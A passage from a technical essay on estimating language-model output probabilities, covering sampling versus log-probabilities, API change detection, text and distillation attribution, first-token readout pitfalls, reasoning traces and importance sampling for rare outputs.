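| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 to 23 | 2.2 |
| 0.51 and 0.50 | 0.00005 | 9,900 to 46,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.0001 and 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 15,000 to 72,000 | 4.6 |

For small differences, JS is proportional to the square of the difference in probability, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many responses. In the last row, the models' probabilities for the rare answer differ by a factor of 100, but sampling can distinguish the models only when that answer appears. One exact log-probability from each model would reveal the difference.

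Asking different questions helps because the information from separate responses adds up. Each token of a long text also adds information. If JS averages 0.02 nats per token, roughly 25 to 115 tokens are enough. But the formula assumes we know both distributions. If we also have to estimate them from samples, we will generally need more data, especially when there are many possible answers.

### Watching an API for changes

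Someone who uses an API may want to know whether it still serves the same model as last month. They know neither the old nor the current distribution, and the change may be small. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes by repeatedly sending the prompt "x" and requesting one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They average each token's log-probability over the earlier calls and over the later ones, then take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They use a permutation test to measure how often randomly dividing the same calls into two groups would give a difference at least as large.

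The comparison of this method with two tests that use only sampled text covered 290 altered versions of five open-weight models. The alterations were fine-tuning, adding noise to the weights and removing some of the weights. One sampled-text test compared 50-token responses to 25 prompts, and the other compared accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. All three tests used ten samples per prompt from each model. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a test scores an altered model higher than an unaltered one. The cost is for sending each method's prompts once an hour for a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

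| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Comparison of 50-token responses | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap, so the log-probability test's clear advantage over the algebra test is its lower cost. It was also more sensitive to the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra test needed about 6% of the weights to be removed and the response comparison about half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning, which changed the weights far less.

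The researchers then monitored 189 API endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

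These 37 cases are probably real shifts in the returned values, because the reporting rule was strict. The difference had to be at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, and the mean change in log-probability had to exceed 1, a factor of 2.7 in probability. This rule would almost certainly miss changes as small as one step of fine-tuning, so the count doesn't show how often providers make small changes.

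A shift in log-probabilities also isn't enough to identify its cause, because new weights, a new system prompt and new hardware can all produce one. In one case, the token names changed but the probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. To attribute the new behaviour to a particular model, a researcher would still have to compare it with that of candidate models.

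### Short lists and unstable values

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned five per token, xAI eight, and the others 20. If a token is on one response's list but not on another's, the researchers give it the lowest log-probability on the list that lacks it, which is an upper bound on its true value.

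The end of the list therefore acts as a floor, as smoothing does for sampled counts. If a token's log-probability falls from −7 to −14 and the list ends at −8, the measured change is 1 instead of 7. But this floor can be much lower than one set by sampling. A log-probability of −10 is a probability of about 0.000045. By the rule of three, it would take about 66,000 sampled responses without the answer to establish an upper bound that low.

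Log-probabilities can also change between identical calls to the same model, whatever the temperature. The logits change slightly depending on which other requests the server processes at the same time, and they may also change because providers can send successive requests to different hardware. A single log-probability from an API is therefore a noisy measurement too. Repeating the call shows how large the noise is, and averaging the results reduces it.

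Providers can also withdraw the access a test relies on. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. Anthropic's API for Claude provides no log-probabilities (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*), so researchers can only estimate them by drawing samples.

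### Testing whether a model wrote a text

Radvand and colleagues propose a test of whether a particular model wrote a given text, which aims to limit the risk of a false accusation. For each token, the test computes −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that token after the preceding text. The average of these values is the *log-perplexity*, which is higher when the model gives the text's tokens lower probabilities. The test also averages the entropy of the model's next-token distribution over all positions in the text.

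If the model wrote the text, the two averages should be close, because entropy is the expected value of −ln p for tokens drawn from the model itself. The test attributes the text to the model if the averages differ by no more than a chosen tolerance t. With a smaller t, the test is less likely to attribute someone else's text to the model, but it misses more of the model's own text. Radvand and colleagues prove that both kinds of error fall exponentially with the length of the text if the alternative author is different enough from the model. In their experiments with exact probabilities, the AUC was between 0.97 and 1.00 in nine settings, and performance levelled off at 30 to 150 tokens.

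Without log-probabilities, the researcher has to draw m samples at every position and use the frequencies instead. If each estimated probability must be within ε of the true one, a standard inequality limits the chance that a given estimate fails to 2e^(−2mε²). For a text of N tokens, the chance of any failure is at most N times as large. Setting this to δ gives the required number of samples per token:

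m = ln(2N/δ) / (2ε²).

For a text of 100 tokens with δ = 0.01, this is about 2,000 samples per token for ε = 0.05 and 50,000 for ε = 0.01. A longer text increases the number of samples per token only slightly because N is inside the logarithm, but halving ε quadruples it.

The full guarantee requires a much smaller ε than either of these. Among other conditions, ε must be at most 1/(2K), where K is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that means about 50 billion samples for each token of the text, which is more than anyone can draw. In practice, Radvand and colleagues report that 1,000 samples per token nearly matched the results with exact probabilities in most settings, though some needed more. Even 1,000 per token means 100,000 samples for a 100-token text, compared with one pass through the model if log-probabilities are available.

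A token with a probability of 0.001 will be missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time. If that token appears in the text being tested, its estimated probability of zero makes the log-perplexity of the whole text infinite. The test's guarantee requires errors smaller than a quarter of the lowest probability the model can give, which prevents zeros but is one reason the guarantee needs so many samples. A researcher with fewer samples has to add a constant to avoid zeros, and that constant affects the result.

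The other problem is the bias in raw entropy described earlier. It makes the estimate about (K − 1)/(2m) nats too low, where K now counts only the tokens the model might realistically choose. For text the model wrote, sampling also makes the log-perplexity too high by about the same amount, because errors in p raise the average of −ln p. This creates a gap of about (K − 1)/m nats between the two averages even when the attribution is correct. With 100 equally likely tokens at each position, the gap is about 0.1 nats for 1,000 samples and 1 nat for 100 samples. A tolerance that works well with exact probabilities could therefore reject the model's own text when the probabilities come from samples.

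Some texts are hard to attribute even with exact probabilities. Radvand and colleagues found more errors when distinguishing models from the same family, and factual passages often had to be longer than news or creative writing to be attributed. The JS calculation would predict both results, since related models give similar probabilities and a factual question leaves little choice of wording.

### Tracing distillation from responses alone

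*Distillation* means training one model, the student, on responses written by another, the teacher. The student may begin as an unrelated model, so its weights may hold no trace of the order of the teacher's training data. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead look for the teacher's habits of sentence construction in the student's writing.

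SCOUT replaces each word with its part of speech and counts sequences of three to five tags, such as determiner, adjective, noun. It averages these counts over each candidate teacher's responses to make a profile, and discards the 15% of sequences that vary least between candidates. It then measures how far the student's responses are from each profile. A candidate with an ordinary style will be close to every model, so SCOUT compares each distance with the distances between that candidate and the other candidates. The most likely teacher is the one to which the student is unusually close.

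The main test used two Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 12 public models that other groups made by training those two further. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 12 on each of four sets of 200 prompts, two about maths and two conversational. It also correctly identified the two original Qwen models as not distilled from R1. With only five prompts, it identified R1 as the teacher of an average of 10.7 of the 12 models on one maths set and 11.7 on one conversational set.

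A competing method, DistillDetect, compares the student's token probabilities with those of an earlier version of the student. When given the version from before distillation, it also identified the teacher for all 12 models on the maths prompts, but for none on one conversational set and only four on the other. When given a version from after distillation, it identified the teacher for only three models on the maths prompts, because it mostly measured the later training. Log-probabilities therefore offer no advantage if the researcher compares them with the wrong baseline.

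SCOUT can work without access to probabilities because it never has to estimate a small one. Each response contains many common grammatical patterns, and their frequencies stabilize quickly. Its task is also narrower, since it only has to choose among a given set of candidates.

The perfect score is narrower evidence than it may seem, because all 12 models share a single teacher and descend from only two distilled models, so they aren't 12 independent tests. Jang and colleagues provide broader evidence from students that they trained themselves, with three different teachers. In these tests, SCOUT could also decline to name a teacher. It identified the teacher of 18 of 19 students trained on maths and 15 of 19 trained on conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, SCOUT never named another model, but with only 19 cases, the true rate of false attributions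 could still be as high as 15%.

Exact attribution became much less reliable when the candidates included models closely related to the teacher. Training the student further on other responses could also prevent all the tested methods from identifying the original teacher. If SCOUT does not identify a teacher, the student may still have learned from one of the candidates.

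## When log-probabilities do not match what the model says

Users receive sampled responses, so counting them measures a model's behaviour directly. A log-probability is exact, but only for the text the researcher chose to score, and the model may usually give its answer in another form.

Suppose we ask the question about the importance of family without requiring a single-letter answer. The response starts with "I" with probability 0.60, "Family" with 0.35, "B" with 0.03 and "A" with 0.02. After "I", the model chooses A 90% of the time ("I'd say very important") and B otherwise. After "Family", it chooses A 95% of the time. The probability of A over all responses is therefore 0.02 + (0.60 × 0.90) + (0.35 × 0.95) = 0.89.

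A first-token readout uses only the 0.02 for A and the 0.03 for B, which it rescales to 0.40 and 0.60, ranking the wrong answer first. The share of A among twenty sampled responses would have a standard error of 0.07, but it would average 0.89. Adding up the probabilities of every response that chooses A would also give 0.89, so the log-probabilities themselves aren't wrong. The readout fails because it leaves out the 95% of responses that don't start with A or B.

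### First tokens and written answers in 2024

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often a model's first-token probabilities and its written answer disagree. They gave six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 opinion questions from OpinionQA, each with the options in ten different orders. For each question, they recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability. They then generated the full response with greedy decoding and used a trained classifier to identify which option it gave.

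The two answers differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, and 13.3% for the largest, with 70 billion. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so sampling error can't explain these mismatches. They usually mean that the first token of the response wasn't an option letter.

Many of the mismatches were refusals. The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer as many as 51% of the opinion questions, but its first-token probabilities would still have given a full distribution of opinions, which a researcher could have compared with any country's.

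Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch for five of the six models but didn't eliminate it. Showing them an example that ended in "Answer: C" often made it worse. With that example, the first-token readout for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. Under the strictest instruction, the readout was C 32% of the time.

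*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that Gemma 7B's first-token answer differed from its written answer on 56.8% of questions in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Gemma usually started by repeating the word "Answer:". Its accuracy was 30.2% when scored by the first token, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and 50.8% when scored by the written answer. Using a later token instead of the first helped only slightly.

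Identifying the option chosen in a written answer is also error-prone. In the 2024 tests on opinion questions, simple string matching identified the right option only 55% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained classifier. A careless parser can therefore introduce as much error as a first-token readout. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) still uses first-token readouts, arguing that parsing is sensitive to formatting, capitalization and wordiness.

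### Newer models

Newer models have the same problem. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the chat version of Gemma 4 31B began its responses to maths problems with very uneven token probabilities, averaging 0.995 for the most likely opening token and 0.0000003 for the twentieth. But when forced to start with each of these tokens, the model solved nearly the same share of problems every time, so the first-token probabilities had little to do with the answer.

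*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two errors. In *misalignment*, the most probable first token isn't an option. In *misinterpretation*, it looks like an option but isn't used as one, as when "A" is the article that begins a sentence. The paper's remedy is *prefilling*, or starting the model's response with fixed words so that the option comes next.

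*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the log-probabilities gave almost no weight to the model's eventual answer. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. The quoted question included its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a probability of about 1 and all five numbers together about 5 × 10⁻¹². Its full response was "A", followed by "50" on the next line, so the forecast came just after the position the researchers scored.

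For the nine models tested with this prompt, including four from the Qwen3 family, the numbers' median share of the first-token probability ranged from 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.39. Deleting the instruction in the quoted question stopped three of the Qwen3 models from starting with an answer letter, which confirms that the instruction was the cause.

These tiny probabilities, rescaled to sum to one, still produced a forecast for every question. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, the forecasts had an AUC of 0.49, so they were no better than chance at predicting which questions the reader would get right. Starting the response with "Out of 100 such readers, about" moved most of the probability onto the numbers and raised the AUC to 0.62.

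Across four models, forecasts read from the written response had an AUC 0.08 lower than those from the prefilled readout. Qwen3-14B, for example, wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages, while its probabilities for the other numbers still varied. A written answer shows what the model does, but a well-placed readout can contain more information about how close the model came to giving a different answer.

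These newer studies don't repeat the 2024 comparison, so they can't show whether mismatches have become rarer. When the prompt strictly limits the format, the two methods can agree well, as they did for OLMo-2-7B in the persona study described earlier. A researcher can check whether they agree for a particular model and prompt by reading a few dozen responses.

### One answer in many wordings

Even if every response starts with the answer, the most probable token can differ from the most probable answer, because an answer can be spelled in more than one way. Suppose the first-token probabilities are 0.40 for "B", 0.35 for "A", 0.15 for "a" and 0.05 for "b". The most probable token is "B", but the most probable answer is A, with 0.50 against 0.45. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports many such cases. The paper describes adding logits, but a researcher should add probabilities,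 because adding logits amounts to multiplying the probabilities.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked models for a random integer and calculated the exact probability of every possible reply. If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, "17" begins with the same token as "1", so the probability of "1" must include the probability that the response stops there. Ansari multiplied each number's token probabilities by the probability of stopping after that number, then added the results for the versions with and without a leading space.

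To check the method, Ansari asked Qwen3-0.6B for an integer from 1 to 30 and sampled 5,000 responses. The calculated probability of a valid reply, meaning a bare integer in the range, was 0.150, and the sampled frequency was 0.144. Among valid replies, the most likely number, 15, had a calculated share of 0.579 and a sampled share of 0.587. Both differences are within sampling error, so log-probabilities and counts agree when they measure the same complete answers. But both shares leave out the roughly 85% of responses that were not bare integers.

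Open-ended questions are harder because nobody can list every wording of an answer. Sampling finds variants such as "parasol" for "umbrella" without the researcher listing them in advance, though it will miss rare ones.

### Probability outside the list

Suppose the option letters have a total first-token probability of M, and every response that starts with an option letter chooses that option. The other responses, with total probability 1 − M, might all choose A or never choose it. The true probability of A is therefore between p(A) and p(A) + 1 − M, where p(A) is the first-token probability of A before rescaling.

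In the family example, M is 0.05, so the readout shows only that A's probability is between 0.02 and 0.97. If M were 0.98, the range would be only 0.02 wide. Rescaling hides how wide the range is, but reporting M takes no extra calculation, because the researcher already needs M to rescale.

M can also vary systematically between questions. If a model hedges or refuses more often on controversial topics, M will be lower on those questions. A readout can therefore distort a correlation across questions even without sampling or smoothing.

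Leaving out the probability of unlisted answers can also make a distance meaningless. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, the untuned model gave almost no probability to the listed human answers, yet its total variation distance from the human distribution was only about 0.5. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, and that sum was about 1 because the human shares add up to 1 and the model's listed probabilities add up to about 0. A distance of 0.5 normally means that half of the probability overlaps, but here almost none did. With an extra category for all other answers, the distance would be close to 1.

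Rescaled numbers can be useful even when M is small. Guo and colleagues also tested a readout from lm-polygraph, a software library for estimating a model's confidence in its answers. The readout is the probability of "True" when the model is prompted to judge whether an answer is true. For three Qwen3 models, "True" and "False" together typically held less than one ten-millionth of the probability. The share of this amount that went to "True" wasn't the distribution of answers the model would give, but it still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.66 on MMLU and 0.86 on trivia questions.

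Prefilling often raises M, but it can fail, and it changes what the researcher is measuring. In Ansari's tests, Mistral-7B-Instruct gave valid integers a total probability below 0.0001 even when its response was prefilled with "Answer:". With the same prefill, Gemma 3 4B gave the number 17 a probability of 1.000. That probability applies to responses that begin with "Answer:", and the model's ordinary responses may be distributed differently.

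### Answers that follow reasoning

Reasoning models work through a question in a long *trace* before answering. In Ansari's tests, Qwen3-0.6B with its default settings gave the marker that opens a trace a first-token probability of 0.99965. All the valid integers together received about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, so a first-token readout was pointless. Ansari switched the reasoning off, which made exact calculation possible, but the results describe a mode that users may not be using.

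Reading the probabilities after the trace doesn't solve the problem, because they depend on what that trace happened to say. The answer distribution averages over all possible traces:

P(A given the prompt) = Σ P(trace given the prompt) × P(A given the prompt and the trace).

Suppose half of a model's reasoning traces support answer A and the other half oppose it. The probability of A is 0.99 after a trace that supports it and 0.01 after one that opposes it, so the model's true probability of answering A is 0.50. A researcher who reads the log-probabilities after a single trace will get 0.99 or 0.01 and may conclude that the model is almost certain.

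For this reason, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on sampled answers in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They asked models to pick values at random from a given distribution, such as a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability. The sampled answers were far from uniform for every model they tested. Qwen3-8B, for example, favoured 7 and 5.

They then switched the reasoning off and read the first-token probabilities of the ten digits. The distances from a uniform distribution are calculated from their figures:

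| Model | Highest probability for a digit | Total variation from uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, base version | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base version | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The base versions, which have had no training as assistants, were much closer to uniform. Gu and colleagues conclude that later training may strengthen the bias, and they treat the logits as support for the sampled results. Both measurements show that the models are biased, but the readouts favoured digits such as 3, 4 and 5, whereas the sampled answers often favoured 7. This difference is expected because the sampled answers include the effect of reasoning and the readouts exclude it. The readouts therefore don't explain why users keep getting 7.

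Sampling can also reveal behaviour that contradicts a model's reasoning. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models, 1,024 times each, to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't predict the choice. An attacker who always targeted the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time against uniformly random choices, but 96.6% of the time against one model and 99.9% against the other two. Strong models can work out that uniform choices are best, so asking them for the right probabilities wouldn't have exposed the problem.

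### Averaging over sampled traces

If log-probabilities are available, a researcher can sample m reasoning traces, read the probability q of answer A after each one, and average the m values. This needs at most a little more computation than counting sampled answers, because the model already calculates these probabilities when it writes an answer.

The average is unbiased, since the mean of q over all traces is exactly the p in the formula above. To compare its error with that of counting, score each response 1 if it chooses A and 0 otherwise. After a given trace, this score has mean q and variance q(1 − q). The total variance of the score is the variance between traces plus the average variance within them:

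p(1 − p) = Var(q) + average of q(1 − q).

Counting has variance p(1 − p)/m, and averaging has variance Var(q)/m. The difference is the average of q(1 − q) divided by m, which is never negative, so averaging is always at least as precise. The two are equally precise if every trace already determines the answer, because q is then always 0 or 1.

With 20 traces and a true probability of 0.20:

| Probability of A after each trace | Standard error, counting | Standard error, averaging |
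|---|---|---|
| always 0.20 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 0.05 for half the traces, 0.35 for the rest | 0.089 | 0.034 |
| 0.99 for a fifth of the traces, 0.0025 for the rest | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| 1 for a fifth of the traces, 0 for the rest | 0.089 | 0.089 |

Long traces often end with the answer already worked out, so many reasoning models will probably resemble the last two rows. In that case, only more traces will help. The researcher can check whether this is so by averaging q(1 − q) over the traces.

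The probabilities from different reasoning traces should be averaged directly, not as logarithms. If answer A has probability 0.99 after one trace and 0.01 after another, the average probability is 0.50, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.10. The probability measured after each trace must also be that of the complete answer, because the final response can start with "The answer is", just as a response without reasoning can.

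For rare answers, averaging over traces can give false confidence. Suppose the probability of A is close to 1 after one trace in 1,000 and one in a million after all the others. The true probability is then about 0.001, but 98% of samples of 20 traces will miss the unusual trace and give an estimate of one in a million, about 1,000 times too low. The standard error will be zero because all 20 values are the same. Counting sampled answers would also give zero in nearly all of those samples, but the rule of three would give an upper bound of 15%.

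### The same idea for comparing two models

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this technique, which statisticians call *Rao–Blackwellization*, to compare the full responses of two models. Calculating the KL divergence exactly would require summing over all possible responses, and there are infinitely many. The usual method instead draws responses from the first model and averages ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second models give each response.

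That average can be very noisy, and it can even be negative, though a true KL divergence never is. In the earlier example, the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 against 0.99 and 0.01, and the KL divergence was 0.14. If each response is one token, a sampled response contributes −0.10 nine times out of ten and 2.30 otherwise. With 20 responses, the standard error is 0.16, which is larger than the divergence itself. In 12% of such sets of 20, every response contributes −0.10, so the average is negative.

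Amini and colleagues still sample the responses, but at each position they calculate the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, given the text so far. They add these values over each response and average over responses. In the one-token example, this always gives 0.14. For longer responses, some randomness remains because the text so far is sampled. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance is never higher than that of the usual method. When they compared GPT-2 before and after fine-tuning it to write positive film reviews, this estimate was the most stable of the methods they tested.

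The method needs the full next-token distribution from both models, so the short lists of top tokens that APIs return aren't enough. It also measures differences in wording, not just in answers. If one model writes "A" and the other writes "The answer is A", the divergence between their responses can be large even if they always choose the same option. The divergence between responses is only an upper bound on the divergence between answers.

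### Importance sampling for rare answers

The chain rule can't give the probability of a rare answer with too many wordings to list, such as "any response that contains profanity". *Importance sampling*, mentioned earlier, combines sampling with log-probabilities to deal with such cases. We draw n responses from a second distribution q that gives the rare answer more often, such as the same model with an added instruction. Then we correct for having made it more common:

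estimated probability = (1/n) Σ s(y) × p(y)/q(y).

Here s(y) is 1 if response y gives the answer and 0 otherwise, and p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of that exact response under the original model and the altered one. A response that the altered model produces 1,000 times as often as the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every response with s(y) = 1 that the original can.

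Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.0001, and the added instruction raises it to 0.20 without changing the relative frequencies of its wordings. Each response that gives this answer then has a weight of 0.0005, and 960 draws give an estimate with a typical error of 6%. Ordinary sampling would need about 2.4 million responses to match that error.

Much of the recent work on this problem starts from *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Its experiments used random inputs rather than responses to one prompt, and tiny models with one to four layers. Each method could use about 65,000 model calls, and the researchers used about four billion to establish the true probabilities. Importance sampling beat methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*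 (2026) tested another method and found that the ranking depends on how researchers count the computation each method uses.

For responses to a fixed prompt, a good sampling distribution q is hard to find. The ideal q would produce only responses that give the rare answer, in the same relative proportions as the original model does. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that sampling directly from this ideal q is infeasible, so researchers have to choose among approximations.

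### When too few draws make the estimate too low

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested many such approximations. They drew 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B for each of 20 prompts and counted features such as profanity, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. This gave accurate frequencies for 21 combinations of prompt and feature, ranging from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. They then altered the model with added instructions, changes to its activations or fine-tuning, and used 960 responses from each altered version to estimate how often the original model produced the feature.

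The estimates were often too low. To see why, suppose a rare answer has two forms. The original model gives one with probability 0.00002 and the other with probability 0.00008, a total of 0.0001. The altered model gives the first form 20% of the time but the second only once in 10,000 responses. About 91% of the time, 960 draws from the altered model will miss the second form, and the estimate will be about 0.00002, a fifth of the true value. If the second form appears once, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.00085, more than eight times the true value. The estimate is correct only on average over many repetitions.

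Xun and colleagues cite a rule that the number of draws needed is roughly e^KL divided by the share of draws that give the rare answer, where KL is the KL divergence from the original model's rare responses to the altered model's. By this rule, 960 draws were enough for 1,394 of the 4,968 altered models that produced the feature often enough to qualify. The median estimate for those 1,394 models was only about 7% too low. Most estimates for the other models were too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of draws needed.

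A poor q can be far worse than ordinary sampling. Profanity in response to "what does 'get sandbagged' mean?" has a probability of about 0.00006, so ordinary sampling produces it about once in 18,000 responses. In one run, the best added instruction selected for this case had a divergence of about 25 nats. The rule would then require about 80 billion draws, even if every one contained profanity.

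Fine-tuning gave the lowest average error, a factor of about four, but it took around four million model calls per task. About three million of these drew ordinary responses from the original model to collect training examples. The median task had 1,221 examples, and counting them would have estimated the frequency to within about 3%. Even for the rarest feature, the typical error would have been about 18%. A researcher who only wants to estimate a probability can therefore stop after drawing those responses. Selecting among added instructions took far fewer calls, but its typical error was a factor of 20 to 90.

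A researcher can't calculate the required number of draws, because the divergence depends on the rare responses they are trying to find. But whatever the quality of q, the estimate is never negative and its average is at most the true probability, so by Markov's inequality it will be 20 or more times too high at most 5% of the time. An estimate of 0.0001 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is above 0.000005. An upper bound has to come from ordinary samples of the original model, and putting the probability below 0.0001 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 responses without the answer.
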